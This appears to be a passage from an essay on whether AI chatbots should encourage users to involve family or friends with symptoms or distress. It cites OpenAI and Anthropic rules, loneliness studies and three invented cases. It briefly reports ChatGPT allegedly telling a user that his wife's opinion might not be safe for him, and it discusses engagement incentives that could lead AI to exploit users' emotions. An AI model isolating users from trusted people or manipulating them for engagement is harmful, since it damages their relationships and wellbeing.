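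OpenAI's October 2025 rules include a section called "Respect real-world ties", which neither users nor companies building on its models can override. Under it, the assistant should support the user's connection to the wider world and may not form any kind of relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. In one example, a user feels like dropping all their friends because they never understand. In the approved answer, the assistant suggests telling the friends so or talking to someone else the user trusts. In the forbidden answer, it invites the user to focus on "what you already have here with me".

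The rule is firmer about what the assistant must not do than about what it should do. In another example, a user feels a little lonely one night. In the approved answer, the assistant offers to talk about it or something else, but does not ask whether there is anyone the user could call.

The approved replies differ for mental distress and physical illness. When a user shows signs of mania, the reply suggests a mental-health professional or "a trusted loved one", and the reply to a suicidal user mentions friends and family. But when a user gets dizzy and cannot see after standing up too quickly, the reply explains the likely cause and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. A relative could help here too, since someone who faints in the bathroom may not know how long they were on the floor.

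Anthropic makes the same distinction. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, it wrote that Claude should point people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends or family. It tested this in long simulated conversations, where Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces in English the instructions that Claude Opus 5 receives before each conversation in Anthropic's own apps. These allow it to suggest "a professional or trusted person" to someone who shows signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, but they mention only doctors and psychiatrists for a diagnosis. They also tell Claude not to ask users to stay in a conversation they are ready to leave.

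Neither company, then, has written a rule for the most common case, in which an adult of sound mind asks about an ordinary symptom. The omission is defensible because OpenAI's rules also forbid the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda, and a chatbot that brought up family in every conversation about a sore throat would come close to having such an agenda.

A company's products may also not behave as its published rules intend. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the document and that it usually writes the rules for zero to three months ahead. If the quotations in Scott Winters's complaint are accurate, ChatGPT did roughly the opposite of respecting real-world ties in July 2025, before the October version of the rules, when it told him that his wife's opinion might not be safe for him.

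### The interest in keeping users

A developer gains when users come back, and a user who rings a sister for advice may have less reason to return to the chatbot. In the same account of its rules, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In its research on emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic lists AI companies' business incentives as one way AI might end up exploiting users' emotions. Outsiders cannot easily check what either company optimises for.

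Users' satisfaction is a poor safeguard. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found rare cases where the exchange undermined a user's ability to make decisions. The affected users at first rated those conversations positively. Training a chatbot on such ratings would do little to teach it to suggest that users consult family or friends.

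Developers also have a commercial incentive to point users back to their families. A line recommending that users talk to their family costs the developer nothing and looks responsible, so a company that fears lawsuits might add it to every answer. Patients in Middlesbrough often disregarded advice to see a doctor even when it came from people they knew, and people would probably ignore a stock sentence from a chatbot more often. A question such as "Is anyone with you?" at least prompts the user to reply.

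### What relatives add and what they can do harm with

The argument for sending people back to their families is partly that a chatbot cannot refuse to leave the room or sit beside the man in the ambulance. Another reason comes from experiments, cited by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which people underestimated others' willingness to help. A chatbot could tell someone who wants to spare a relative that the relative might rather know, which is more useful than a general recommendation to seek support.

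One objection is that many users ask a chatbot because they want privacy, as the surveys by Pew and KFF suggest. A man who has finally typed a question about impotence may close the window if the reply suggests that he discuss it with his family. If he then asked nobody else, he would lose more than that one conversation.

Some homes are unsafe. A woman whose husband controls her may describe him in her first message just as a woman with a busy husband would, so the chatbot can't tell them apart. Advising her to confide in him, or to bring him to the appointment, could remove her only chance to speak to a doctor alone. Some LGBTQ+ respondents in a study by Hobbs and colleagues expected less bias from a chatbot than from the people around them. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend chatbots that strengthen people's contact with others who can inform them, rather than replace it. For these users,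 that could mean an online community or a friend in another town, and need not involve parents.

Relatives and neighbours can also give bad advice or delay care, as some did in the Ibadan and stroke interviews. This is a good reason for assistants not to tell people to "talk it over" with someone, which invites a discussion of whether to act at all. It is a much weaker reason not to suggest asking a relative for specific help, such as driving to the clinic, holding a phone or counting breaths.

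Suggesting that someone talk to family or friends can be paternalistic, depending on how the chatbot does it. An adult who asks what to put on a burn does not need marriage advice. A friend could ask once whether the person had told someone close to them without being paternalistic, but asking repeatedly would be interfering.

### Experiments on chatbots and human contact

No experiment appears to have tested whether people act differently on a physical symptom when a chatbot encourages them to involve relatives. The most closely related studies are about loneliness and closeness, and in the best of them participants lost access to chatbots.

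Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI for two weeks and 319 for one day, and used software to block more than thirty AI assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations that participants shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

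Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.099, p = 0.028). This is a small effect, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the two-week group also reported more in-person contact (β = 0.183) and more social support (β = 0.104). According to the abstract, they spent more time socialising too, but averaged over the fortnight, that difference could have been chance (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened over time. They worked about as long as the others, and their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change.

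When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the answers reported little or no change, and 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, including asking friends, family or colleagues questions. The 7.7% may be an undercount, because the question was about social life in general and some people may have asked a relative something without thinking it worth reporting.

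Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.164, p = 0.016). This result is less certain because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group reported using AI less afterwards than the one-day group did, which a developer might fear would happen if its assistant sent users elsewhere. However, there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT usage records that some participants shared.

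Taking AI away is a less targeted intervention than changing what it recommends. A chatbot that sometimes suggested calling a friend would probably have a smaller effect on loneliness than a complete ban, but it would keep any benefits that a ban would remove.

*Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that joins a conversation between two people who are close to each other and prompts them, step by step, to reminisce. An experiment with 48 people compared it with a simpler chatbot that only offered memory cues. Both improved people's mood and sense of closeness, but Remini had the stronger effect, and its users felt more in tune with their partners and found them more responsive. Both members of each pair had already agreed to talk, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot could persuade a reluctant man to start the conversation.

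In longer observational research, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of chatbots for company to lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. This finding concerns companionship and may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a rash twice a year.

A developer could easily test this directly. When users describe a new symptom that is not urgent, the developer could ask a random half of them whether there is anyone they would like to tell, then question everyone a week later. If half of users normally tell someone, detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,600 people in each group. A study of missed emergencies would need far more. Researchers should also ask whether anyone regretted telling someone, since the suggestion could help on average but still put a few people in danger.

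### A simple rule applied to three people

Under a cautious rule, a chatbot would ask the user before suggesting anyone, suggest only people the user trusts, and never let this delay urgent care. Three invented cases show where the rule works and where it needs to change.

When the man with the tight chest types his question at ten o'clock, the chatbot should first ask about his breathing, his arm and whether he is sweating, as the pharmacist did. It should tell him to call an ambulance if his answers are worrying or he is unsure. It should ask about his wife or who else is in the house only after that. The part of the rule about urgent care therefore has to come before the other two parts.

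His wife easily passes the test of trust, but the slowness of spouses in Alonzo's study suggests that he may persuade her to agree with him. "Talk to your wife about it" would invite him to try, unlike "Tell your wife you are calling an ambulance, and ask her to unlock the door." If he replies that she is asleep and he doesn't want to wake her, the chatbot can answer that she would almost certainly rather be woken.

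The second case is a girl of fifteen who thinks she may be pregnant and is afraid of her father. A chatbot that recommended "talking to your parents" could do her serious harm. Under the rule, the chatbot avoids this by asking whom she trusts, who might be an aunt or a school nurse. OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), similarly encourage "offline relationships and trusted resources" and do not require teenagers to turn to their parents.

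The chatbot should also ask what she thinks would happen if her father found out, because "afraid" can mean different things. Many teenagers fear a parent's disappointment, and some of them would find the parent kinder than they expected. Others fear violence and need the opposite advice.

Automatic alerts are a worse problem for her. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI can notify the parent of signs of acute distress. Trusted Contact, which would let her choose somebody else, is for adults only. If she typed that she could not go on, the notice might go to the man she is afraid of. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, but somebody would have to check the choice, because a girl of fifteen may trust the person who is harming her, such as a much older boyfriend.

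An emergency can also outweigh her wishes. Sudden, severe pain on one side of her lower abdomen could mean an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The chatbot should then tell her to go to hospital, even though her father may find out, and help her think about who could go with her.

The third case is an eighty-year-old widow whose ankles have been swollen for three weeks. Her husband would have noticed. When the chatbot asks whether someone nearby could help, she says there is nobody. The rule of pointing people back to family and friends can't help her, though she needs help the most. Swollen ankles at her age can be a sign of heart failure, so the chatbot should advise her to see a doctor soon, whatever she says about her family.

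Repeating the suggestion to turn to family and friends might only hurt someone who has already tried it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who tried to put human connection first but said, "It never really works," and ended up in bed alone, chatting with the app. People like this have usually heard the advice already but lack somebody to act on it with.

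Human guidance seems to make online help for loneliness more effective. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* tested a ten-week online course, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, with 243 lonely adults. Those who took the course ended up less lonely than a waiting-list group (d = 0.57, a medium effect), and participants with a human guide improved more than those who received automated messages (d = 0.42). A modern chatbot might do better than those messages, but the result is a reason to refer the widow to a visiting service or a club with a named organiser, if her town has one.

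She may also have answered too quickly. "Is there someone nearby?" leaves out a daughter in another country, and "someone who could help" leaves out anyone she thinks is too busy. The chatbot could instead ask who last phoned her. If it was the daughter, the chatbot could offer to draft a two-line message asking her to look at her mother's ankles on a video call that evening. The widow can delete the draft if she doesn't like it.
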